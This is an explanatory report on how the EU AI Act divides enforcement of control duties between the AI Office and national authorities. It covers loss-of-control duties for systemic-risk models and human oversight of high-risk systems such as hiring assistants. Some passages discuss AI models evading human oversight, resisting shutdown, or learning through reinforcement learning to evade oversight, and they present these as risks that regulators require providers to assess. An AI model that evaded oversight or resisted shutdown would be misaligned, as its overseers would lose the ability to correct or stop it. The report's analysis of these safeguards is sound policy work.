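# How the EU AI Office and national authorities divide the enforcement of AI control duties

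## What control duties does the AI Act impose, and why does it have two enforcers?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. Part of the Act concerns control, meaning whether people can direct, correct and stop the AI they build and use. Developers of the most capable AI models must manage the risk of losing control over them. Companies that make or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, must keep it under human oversight.

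The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties for the models, while authorities in the 27 member states enforce them for most of the sensitive uses. In July 2026 an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "Digital Omnibus on AI"), moved supervision of some of those uses to the AI Office and postponed the human oversight duties.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

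Suppose a supermarket chain recruits staff with a hiring assistant, a program that reads job applications, scores the applicants and suggests whom to interview. The software firm that makes the assistant builds it on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. The firm pays another company, an AI developer, for access to the model.

The AI Act treats the language model and the hiring assistant as two different things. Under the amended text, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different applications. The language model qualifies because it could also draft contracts or answer customers' questions. The hiring assistant is an AI system, which is the product or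 service that people use. An AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The Act then gives each company a role. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its own work. The AI developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the hiring assistant, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. These roles can change. If the supermarket chain took a general chatbot that nobody had classed as high-risk and used it to rank job applicants, Article 25 would make the chain a provider, with a provider's duties.

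Two further labels decide which control duties apply. The "high-risk" label applies to systems and depends on what they are for. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers eight areas including education, credit scoring, policing and employment. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot argue this if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, as a program that scores applicants does.

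Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as "systemic-risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this condition once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, and may try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

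One label depends on how a system is used and the other on how capable its model is, so a product can involve either label, both or neither. A hiring assistant that runs on a small, cheap model is a high-risk system without a systemic-risk model. A program that writes birthday poems with one of the world's strongest models contains a systemic-risk model but is not a high-risk system. In the running example, suppose that the language model is among the most capable available and that the software firm has built a high-risk system on it, so both labels apply.

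### The two sets of control duties

The loss-of-control duties rest on Article 55, which obliges providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against cyberattack. The article does not name loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, change or shut down a model, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary 2025 document that sets out how providers can meet their duties. The Commission also lists loss of control among the systemic risks that the rules cover, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), a news report from the eve of enforcement. A provider that does not sign the Code still has the duties and must show the Commission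 another adequate way of meeting them.

Articles 14 and 26 set out the human oversight duties. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

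All three companies in the example therefore have control duties. The AI developer must assess whether its model could escape human direction, and reduce that risk. The software firm must give recruiters a way to override a score. The supermarket chain must assign someone who understands the scores and has the authority to reject them. "Control" may not mean the same thing in each case, because the first duty concerns a model that escapes its makers, while the other two concern a recruiter who trusts a score too readily.

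### Where the split came from

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as combining bans on some practices with a conformity assessment regime based on existing EU product rules.

Those rules cover goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. They state safety requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn these into technical specifications. The manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, sometimes with the help of an outside testing body, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The product can then be sold throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect what is on sale and can order unsafe goods off the market.

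The AI Act follows the same sequence for high-risk systems, including the CE mark. Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems as though they were products. Member states already had authorities to police products, and adopting the product model gave such authorities responsibility for AI systems as well.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Product law regulates products largely according to their intended purpose, and the AI Act likewise applies its requirements to high-risk systems in light of their intended purpose. A language model has no particular purpose, and its developer may not know that a software firm is turning it into a hiring assistant. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that lawmakers added separate rules for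 general-purpose models later in the negotiations. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

The wording of the Act's articles suggests two reasons for giving this power to the Commission, though the articles state neither. By definition, a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the systems that companies build on a model, so an authority in one member state would see only a fraction of its effects. Article 64 also requires the Commission to develop EU expertise in AI through the AI Office, and lawmakers may have doubted that each of the 27 member states could recruit specialists in the most advanced models.

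Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the product template assumes that a system has a clear boundary when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the companies involved. They accept that this may be workable for conventional AI, but think it is likely to fail for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. A hiring assistant that only scores applications fits the assumptions well enough. But if it also writes to applicants, arranges interviews and sends out rejections by itself, and then does something nobody intended, the fault could lie in the model, in the software around it or in the way the supermarket chain set it up. This matters for both enforcers because different authorities are responsible for overseeing these parts.

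The 2026 amendment also changed how enforcement is divided. The AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for certain products and public functions. If the AI developer in the example sold its own hiring assistant, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would still supervise the software firm's rival product built on the same model.

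### The AI Office, the national authorities and their advisers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, unlike a true EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, which is a separate legal body. Article 3 defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to it as a reference to the Commission. It sits in DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because its tasks imply some freedom to run its own operations, but the law gives it no formal independence.

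The Commission, which supervises AI through the AI Office, also promotes the European AI industry and invests in it. Lawmakers left this arrangement open to change. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to report by August 2029 on whether enforcement needs a separate EU agency.

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority for AI. A state may set up a new body or give the job to existing ones, and the Act sets defaults for some sectors. The authority that oversees medical devices normally covers AI in those devices, and the financial supervisor normally covers high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. Article 70 also requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially, while the article on the AI Office has no such requirement. One authority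 in each state serves as the single point of contact for the Commission and the public.

Many member states were late in setting this up. Only eight had notified the Commission of a single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The number may well have grown since, and a state that had not sent a notification may still have had an authority, but the delay affected the timetable.

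The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, is one of two other bodies that advise the enforcers. It has one representative from each member state. It issues opinions and recommendations to promote consistent enforcement across the EU, but it cannot sanction companies. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote, provides its secretariat, and must consult it before evaluating a general-purpose model.

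The Commission selects the scientific panel's experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel mainly supports the AI Office. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an investigation. National authorities can also call on the panel's experts, though their states may have to pay. In November 2026, Jean Carberry chaired the Board and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired the panel, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

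### When the duties apply

The control duties start on different dates, and for the models the duties came a year before the power to enforce them.

| Date | What starts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the loss-of-control duties | Nobody in the first year |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | AI Office |
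| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | Human oversight duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Mostly national authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | Human oversight duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mostly national authorities |

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on schedule on 2 August 2026, after a year without enforcement. Euronews reported the change that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

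Article 111, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the hiring assistant runs on a model from early 2025, the AI Office cannot yet hold the developer to the loss-of-control duties for that model. Models released in September 2025 or later have no such grace period, so this enforcement gap narrows as developers replace their older models.

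The 2026 amendment delayed the human oversight duties. Under the original Act, they were to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's new powers, and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to standards bodies not having finished the technical standards that providers need, and to member states having been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment systems. The European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, records 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

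The two-enforcer design was only part of the reason for the delay. The duties that one central office enforces began on time. The delayed duties depend on 27 national systems, but also on technical standards that would have been late under any enforcer.

As a result, no authority can enforce the human oversight duties in December 2026. The AI Office can demand that the developer of a recent systemic-risk model explain how it manages loss of control, and the Commission can fine the developer for falling short. But nobody can require the software firm to build an override into its hiring assistant under Article 14, or the supermarket chain to train the recruiter who uses it under Article 26. The AI Office already has competence over hiring assistants that a model's own developer sells, but like the national authorities, it has no human oversight duties to enforce until December 2027.

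Even then, Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no final date. A software firm that launched its hiring assistant in November 2027 could keep selling it to supermarkets without meeting Article 14 as long as it didn't significantly change the design. The exemption may not last long in practice, since replacing the underlying language model could count as a significant change.

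## Which authority supervises which AI system?

Under the AI Act, which authority supervises an AI system depends on who made the model, who made the system and which company has to comply with the duty in question, so one hiring assistant can have two supervisors. The Act contains no list that matches products to supervisors.

### Models and systems

Under Article 88, the AI Office alone supervises all general-purpose AI models, regardless of what other companies build with them. This includes small models whose developers are required to have little more than documentation and a copyright policy.

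Systems start from the opposite position. Article 74 leaves them to national market surveillance authorities, and Article 75(1) then takes two groups away. The current wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for:

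- same-provider systems, meaning systems based on a general-purpose model where one provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system;
- platform systems, meaning systems that are, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine.

National authorities continue to supervise every other system, including the many that companies build on models they buy from others. Member states' governments received this assurance in a 2025 working document of the Council of the EU, where they negotiate laws, while they were considering the change. The only other exception is the EU's own institutions, whose AI systems the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

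The AI Office already had some of this power. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new wording shows that the original Article 75 let the Office monitor and supervise AI systems built on a model from the same provider. But the original text did not call the power exclusive, so a national authority could have argued that it was responsible for the same hiring assistant. The 2026 amendment ruled out that argument. It also extended the rule to companies in the same undertaking and to platform systems, and added several exceptions.

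The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the signed text of the amendment, explains its treatment of same-provider systems in its preamble. It cites coherence, clarity and effectiveness, along with the reach of systems connected to models that the Commission already supervises. That existing supervision only partly explains the rule, because the Commission supervises every general-purpose model, including the one that the software firm buys for its hiring assistant. A stronger reason may be that one company is responsible for both the model and the system. If the AI developer's own assistant keeps ignoring recruiters' corrections, the developer cannot blame a supplier, and one authority can examine the model and the software around it together.

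The platform group depends on a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online services in the EU. Under that law, the Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and supervises how they manage risks. Article 75(1) of the AI Act puts the AI systems integrated into these services under the AI Office's supervision, whatever model they use. This includes older recommendation algorithms and chatbots supplied by outside firms. The Commission designated LinkedIn in 2023, so the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool integrated into LinkedIn.

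According to the preamble, review of these systems starts with the risk assessments and audits that platforms must already carry out under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

### The exceptions for same-provider systems

Four exceptions return same-provider systems to national authorities:

- **Regulated products.** This covers systems related to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and cars.
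- **Critical infrastructure.** Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.
- **Certain police, border and financial systems.** The exception applies to systems that these bodies provide themselves, subject to a condition discussed below.
- **The administration of justice.** This covers the part of point 8 of Annex III on systems that help courts to research and interpret facts and law. The other part of point 8, on systems meant to influence elections, has no exception.

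The system's use then determines which national authority takes over. Article 74 sets defaults for regulated products and financial services. It also requires member states to assign supervision of high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections to their data protection authority or to a body that meets similar conditions of independence. It sets no default for power grids, or for hiring outside these cases, so each member state chooses the authority.

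The product exception works differently for the two sections of Annex I. The human oversight duties apply directly only to high-risk systems in products under Section A, which includes medical devices. Section B includes cars and aircraft, and the 2026 amendment also moved machinery there. For Section B products, the AI Act's requirements apply to companies through the product laws. For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A developer that put its own model in charge of a factory robot's safety functions would therefore answer to a national machinery authority under machinery law.

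The critical infrastructure and justice exceptions depend on how a system is used, while the exception for police, border and financial systems depends on who provides it. If an AI developer sells banks a credit-scoring system built on its own model, the banks use the system but do not provide it, so the exception does not apply and the AI Office supervises the developer. If a bank trained a general-purpose model and built its own credit-scoring system on it, the national financial supervisor would be responsible instead. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' comments on a February 2026 draft, shows that Ireland asked whether credit scoring would fall to the AI Office under Article 75 or to financial supervisors under Article 74(6). Under the final text, it can fall to either, depending on who provides the system.

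That exception also has a drafting problem. It applies to systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". But Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, and the rule on police and border systems is in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception can never apply to a police force, and the AI Office would supervise a force that built both a general-purpose model and a system based on it. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, since they would have had no reason to mention the police. A court would probably apply the condition only to financial institutions, or treat the reference as a mistake.

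In its comments on the February draft, Austria considered it possible and even likely that police forces would develop general-purpose models. It argued that an EU authority that is not politically independent should not supervise police, border and judicial bodies, and asked for an exception covering everything under Article 74(8). The final exception is narrower. If the AI developer sells a police force a system for assessing evidence, the AI Office supervises the developer, and national authorities supervise only the force's own use of the system.

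The four exceptions apply only to the point on same-provider systems, not to the point on platform systems. For example, if an AI developer sells a symptom checker that legally counts as a medical device as a separate app, a national authority enforces the AI Act against the developer. If the developer integrates the same program into a very large platform, the AI Office enforces the Act instead, while the national authority continues to enforce medical device law.

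The omission looks deliberate. The February draft had the same structure, and in a note on an earlier version, the Presidency of the Council of the EU described the critical infrastructure exception as concerning systems built on the same provider's model. The preamble also mentions exceptions when explaining the same-provider rule but not when discussing platforms. Still, Article 74(3) assigns AI in regulated products to the sectoral authority without mentioning platforms, so a medical device authority could dispute this reading.

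### Providers and deployers

Even where the AI Office has exclusive competence, Article 75(1) limits that competence to the provider and to a deployer that is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. According to the preamble, national authorities still supervise other deployers.

If a supermarket chain buys an AI developer's own hiring assistant, the AI Office supervises the developer's design duty under Article 14, and a national authority supervises the chain's staffing duty under Article 26. If the developer uses the assistant to hire its own engineers, the AI Office supervises both duties.

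The division follows the Act's roles, but the two duties are closely connected in practice. If recruiters at the supermarket chain never reject a score, the developer may have hidden the override button behind several menus, or the chain's managers may have told recruiters not to waste time on it. The AI Office would be responsible for the developer's design, and the national authority for the managers' instructions. Someone who complains about an unfair rejection is unlikely to know which happened, and an authority may not know until it has looked at both companies.

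The rule also leaves out importers and distributors, although the Act gives them duties of their own. Article 75(1) mentions only providers and certain deployers, so a company that only imports or resells the AI developer's assistant presumably stays under national supervision. The company that made the system and the company that brought it into the EU could then have different supervisors.

### Six configurations

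The table applies the rules to six products. Except in the chatbot row, it assumes that the deployer is independent of the provider.

| Product | Model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model developer's own hiring assistant | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| The same assistant, built by a start-up on a bought-in model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
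| A model developer's own safety system for a power grid | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| A model developer's own medical device | AI Office | National authority, normally the one for medical devices | National authority, normally the one for medical devices |
| A chatbot inside a very large platform | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office if the platform company is also the provider or in its undertaking; otherwise national authority |
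| A hiring assistant from a start-up that has modified a model so heavily that it becomes a model provider | AI Office | Probably AI Office | National authority |

The two hiring assistants at the top may do the same job, carry the same risks and even run on the same model. In its comments on the February draft, Germany objected that supervision would change arbitrarily with the model's developer instead of following the system's risk. This criticism still applies to hiring under the final rule, but less to power grids and medical devices, where the system's use determines which authority supervises it. Germany also thought it important that the AI Office supervise systems from developers of systemic-risk models. The final rule goes further and covers systems from developers of any general-purpose model.

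For the power grid, the exception applies only if the system is a safety component. A program that shuts down an overloaded line would normally qualify. If the same developer also supplied a program that only helps the grid company buy cheaper electricity, the AI Office would supervise the developer for that program, unless its failure could endanger people or property. The grid company could then be using two products from one developer with different supervisors. This split matters little for the control duties, because the purchasing program would not be high-risk under point 2 of Annex III and would carry no human oversight duties on that ground.

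The medical device exception is wider because it covers systems "related to" regulated products, whether or not they are high-risk. The developer therefore does not get a second supervisor for a harmless feature of the device. The AI Office still supervises the model inside the device. If that model poses systemic risk, the AI Office assesses whether it could escape human direction, and the authority supervising the device assesses whether a doctor can overrule its diagnosis.

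Human oversight duties usually don't apply to a chatbot inside a very large platform, because ordinary conversation is not a high-risk use. They do apply if the chatbot also screens job applicants, and which authority supervises the deployer then depends on who provides the chatbot. If the platform company provides it, the AI Office supervises the company as both provider and deployer. If an independent firm provides it under its own name, the AI Office supervises that firm, but a national authority supervises the platform company, which is only a deployer. This is odd, because the Commission already supervises the platform under the Digital Services Act. Private individuals who use the chatbot are not deployers, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

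The last row depends on guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. They cover companies that further train an existing general-purpose model. As a rough criterion, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

That threshold is high for the most capable models. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the start-up would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵, twice the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. For a small, freely available model trained with 3 × 10²³ operations, it would have to use more than 10²³, which a well-funded start-up could do.

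A start-up whose modification exceeds the threshold becomes the provider of both the modified model and the hiring assistant based on it, so it appears to meet the same-provider test. The AI Office would then supervise the start-up for both, and the original developer for the original model. If the modification fell just below the threshold, a national authority would supervise the assistant.

Some doubt remains, because the guidelines do not bind the courts. They were also written before the 2026 amendment, to settle who has a model provider's duties. The start-up could argue that it did not "develop" the whole model, since its duties for the model cover only its modification. But treating the start-up as the model's provider under one part of the Act and not under another would be hard to defend.

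### Unclear edges

#### When is a system "based on" a model?

Article 75(1) applies to systems "based on" general-purpose models, but the Act does not define the phrase. In its objection to the February draft, Austria pointed out that the Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that serves a variety of purposes, while a high-risk system has a specific intended purpose against which authorities can test it. On this view, no system can be both, so the AI Office could never supervise a high-risk system under Article 75(1).

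The final text does not support that conclusion. It requires only the model, not the system, to be general-purpose, and other paragraphs of Article 75 expressly refer to high-risk systems under the AI Office's competence. The exceptions would also make little sense if the rule already excluded every high-risk system.

It is unclear whether a system is "based on" a general-purpose model if the model performs only a minor task in it or was used only to generate its training data. In the AI developer's hiring assistant, for example, a small statistical program might produce the scores while the language model only writes rejection letters. Or the developer might use its large model to generate examples, train a small scoring model on them and sell a product that contains only the small model.

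#### What if a system uses several models?

The developer's assistant might use the developer's own model to score applicants and a competitor's to write letters. Article 75(1) refers to "models" and then to "the model" that must have the same provider as the system. It is unclear whether one matching model is enough for the AI Office to supervise the assistant, or whether all of them must match. If all must match, a developer could avoid the AI Office's supervision by adding a minor component from a competitor. Requiring only one match therefore seems better, although an equally minor component of the developer's own could then bring a system under the AI Office's supervision.

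For human oversight, a sensible test would be which model produces the output that people have to oversee. In this example that output is the score, so the developer's own model would determine which authority supervises the system. The Act neither adopts nor rules out such a test. The test would also be hard to apply to products that choose a model for each request, for instance by price. The developer's model might score one applicant and a competitor's model the next, and an authority could hardly supervise the scoring of only some applicants.

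#### Who "developed" the system?

Under Article 3, a provider may also have someone else develop the system that it markets. Suppose the software firm builds a hiring assistant on the AI developer's model, and the developer sells the assistant under its own brand. The developer is then the provider of both the model and the assistant, which suggests that the AI Office is responsible, even though the developer's staff may have written none of the assistant's code. If the software firm sells the same product under its own name, a national authority is responsible.

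A supermarket chain can become a provider under Article 25 by using an AI developer's general chatbot to rank job applicants. A national authority is the more natural choice to supervise the chain, because the chain did not develop the model, has no corporate connection with the developer, and takes the provider's place under Article 25. But Article 75(1) assigns supervision according to who developed the model and the system. Since the AI developer developed both, a literal reading could put the chain under the AI Office.

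#### What is the "same undertaking"?

The Act does not define "undertaking" either. Czechia and Italy asked for clarification of the February draft, according to the Council of the EU. Czechia noted that the Act's article on fines uses the word for a single offender. Italy warned that member states might interpret it differently and come into conflict with the AI Office over who was responsible, and it suggested "group" as an alternative. Poland was worried about avoidance, because a developer could place its model and its products in separate, formally independent companies that were in fact fully dependent.

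Article 75(1) refers to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", so an undertaking must be able to include more than one company. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, describes the test as membership of the same corporate group.

EU competition law defines an undertaking more precisely, as an economic unit that may consist of several companies. A subsidiary belongs to its parent's undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over it, which the Court of Justice presumes when the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares. If the same meaning applies here, Poland's paper separation would not work.

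Partial ownership is harder to judge. Suppose a large software group owns 30% of the AI developer, has a seat on its board and builds its hiring assistant on the developer's model under a long-term contract. The two companies depend on each other, but the group may not have decisive influence over the developer. If it doesn't, they are separate undertakings, and the assistant stays under national supervision. The AI Office and a national authority could disagree about whether the same shareholder agreement gives the group decisive influence.

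#### Can a company change its supervisor?

A company can to some extent change which authority supervises its AI system, although the change may be expensive. The software firm's assistant stays under national supervision if the firm switches from one outside model supplier to another. If the firm trained its own general-purpose model, or modified an existing one heavily enough, the AI Office would become the supervisor. The AI developer could move its assistant to national supervision by building it on a competitor's model or by selling the assistant business to an independent buyer. Setting up a wholly owned subsidiary would probably not be enough.

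None of these steps changes what human oversight requires of the provider, so a company gains only if it expects one enforcer to be easier to deal with than another. A software firm that sells in ten countries may have to deal with ten national authorities, whereas the AI developer has one supervisor throughout the EU for its role as provider. But a firm that sells mainly in one country might prefer an authority it knows, especially if that authority has few staff for AI. For most companies, the cost of a model and the quality of its output will probably matter more than who the enforcer is.

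A takeover is more likely to change which authority is responsible. If the AI developer bought the software firm, the hiring assistant would become a same-provider system even if the product stayed the same. The AI Office would then supervise its provider, and national authorities would supervise only the independent deployers. Article 75 has no rule for a national investigation already under way at that point.

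## Do the two sets of duties mean the same thing by control?

Both sets of duties concern people's ability to direct and stop an AI, but they address different failures. One deals with a model that nobody can restrain, and the other with a recruiter, doctor or clerk who cannot understand, reject or halt what a particular system is doing. Both cover stopping an AI, and the findings of different authorities are most likely to look contradictory on that point.

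### The wording of the duties

The definition of loss of control used so far comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts, including the working group chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of the chapter. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess loss of control and three other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

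The Code also lists sources of systemic risk. Some are capabilities (what a model can do), such as the ability to evade human oversight. Others are propensities (what a model tends to do). The law firm BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice* gives misalignment with human intent and unreliable performance as examples. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code counts the level of human oversight around a model as another source. A provider therefore has to consider both whether its model could evade oversight and how much oversight the model is likely to have.

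Article 14(4), in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, starts from the people who oversee a high-risk system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
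- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider must supply a system that makes everything on this list possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.

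The Code's definition has no counterpart to automation bias, and Article 14 does not mention models that try to avoid supervision. But a model's behavior can still create a problem under Article 14. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. They treat this as a human oversight problem for the company that builds the agent, while the Code treats the same ability as a source of systemic risk to be handled by the company that trains the model.

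### The legal effect of the Code

The definition of loss of control comes from the Code, which is voluntary, but Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the AI Office must assume a provider complies unless it can show otherwise.

*AI Act Documents* reproduces the Code's objectives, which state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under Article 55, the presumption of compliance comes from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory that followed the Code could still breach the Act if its assessment missed a serious risk.

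CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission confirmed in an opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The opinion is weaker than the implementing act envisaged in the preamble to the original Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, because it does not give the Code general validity in the EU.

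Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign, so it has not accepted the Code's definition. The AI Office would have to argue from the general wording of Article 55 that Meta must assess loss of control.

### Object, standard, timing and evidence

| | Loss-of-control duties | Human oversight duties |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, including how it behaves with tools and inside larger systems | One system, in its intended use and foreseeable misuse |
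| Standard | The remaining risk is acceptable | People can oversee the system effectively |
| Timing | During development, before release and while the model is on the market | Design before sale, oversight during use |
| Evidence | Model evaluations, risk modelling, outside evaluators' findings and incident data | Technical documentation, instructions for use, logs and the deployer's staffing |

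Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. Under the Code, the provider defines risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities, adds a safety margin for uncertainty and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Under Article 14, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. In both cases the company judges first, and the authority may review that judgement later.

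The same technology can nevertheless meet one standard and fail the other. A developer can reduce the risk of losing control by making its model less able to evade supervision, whether or not anyone is watching a particular copy. Compliance with Article 14 depends on what the overseer can do, so a hiring assistant that scores candidates very well still falls short if the recruiter cannot reject a score.

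The evidence also reaches the authorities differently. A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report on its evaluations and safeguards by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The software firm doesn't have to file a comparable report, but it registers its hiring assistant in an EU database and keeps the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. The AI Office should therefore have a developer's argument about control before anything goes wrong, while a national authority may not look closely at a hiring assistant until someone complains.

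### Must deployers carry out the oversight measures?

Article 14(3) lets the provider ensure oversight by building measures into the system or by identifying measures for the deployer to implement. Suppose the software firm, in its instructions, requires the supermarket chain to have a second recruiter review a sample of rejections every week. If the measure is suitable, the firm has met its part of the duty by writing this down. It is less clear what happens if the chain never does the review.

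Gardhouse and colleagues think the chain may have broken no rule. They argue that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They regard the monitoring duty in Article 26 as passive, since it requires a deployer to observe the system and suspend it when a risk appears. The only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to assign competent people. They conclude that providers must design for oversight, but deployers need not put the specified measures into practice.

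The Act's wording gives good reasons to disagree. Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with those instructions. A chain that skips the weekly review is not following the instructions. Article 26(3) also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The chain can therefore choose which recruiter does the review and when, but the wording presupposes that someone does it.

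The German engineering association VDE reads the Act this way. Its guidance on AI in healthcare states that the provider either builds in oversight measures or plans them for the deployer to implement. It lists implementing these measures among the deployer's tasks under Article 26(3).

This second reading fits the text better, although Gardhouse and colleagues have a point that the duty can require very little. Article 26 contains no minimum list of measures, so the deployer's duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If these only recommend "regular human review", the chain could look at three applications a year and claim to have complied. An authority would then have to argue that the chain's measures were not appropriate, or that the firm's instructions were too vague to meet Articles 13 and 14. If the provider also developed the model, different authorities may be responsible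 for those two arguments under the division of supervision described above.

### Stopping an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code offers little on how to stop an agent. It names loss of control and the evasion of oversight as concerns, but does not cover model-level emergency stops or oversight protocols. They consider a brief reference to making a model's reasoning transparent the closest it comes. The Code lists other possible safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, but providers decide which are suitable.

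This is a gap in the guidance, but a developer still can't ignore the subject. The definition of loss of control includes shutting down a model, so a signatory that never examined whether its model resists shutdown would have a poor assessment. The Code's silence has a practical reason. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off access to it, but usually doesn't control the email account, calendar or database that a customer has connected. The company that builds the agent is better placed to design a stop button that works across all of them.

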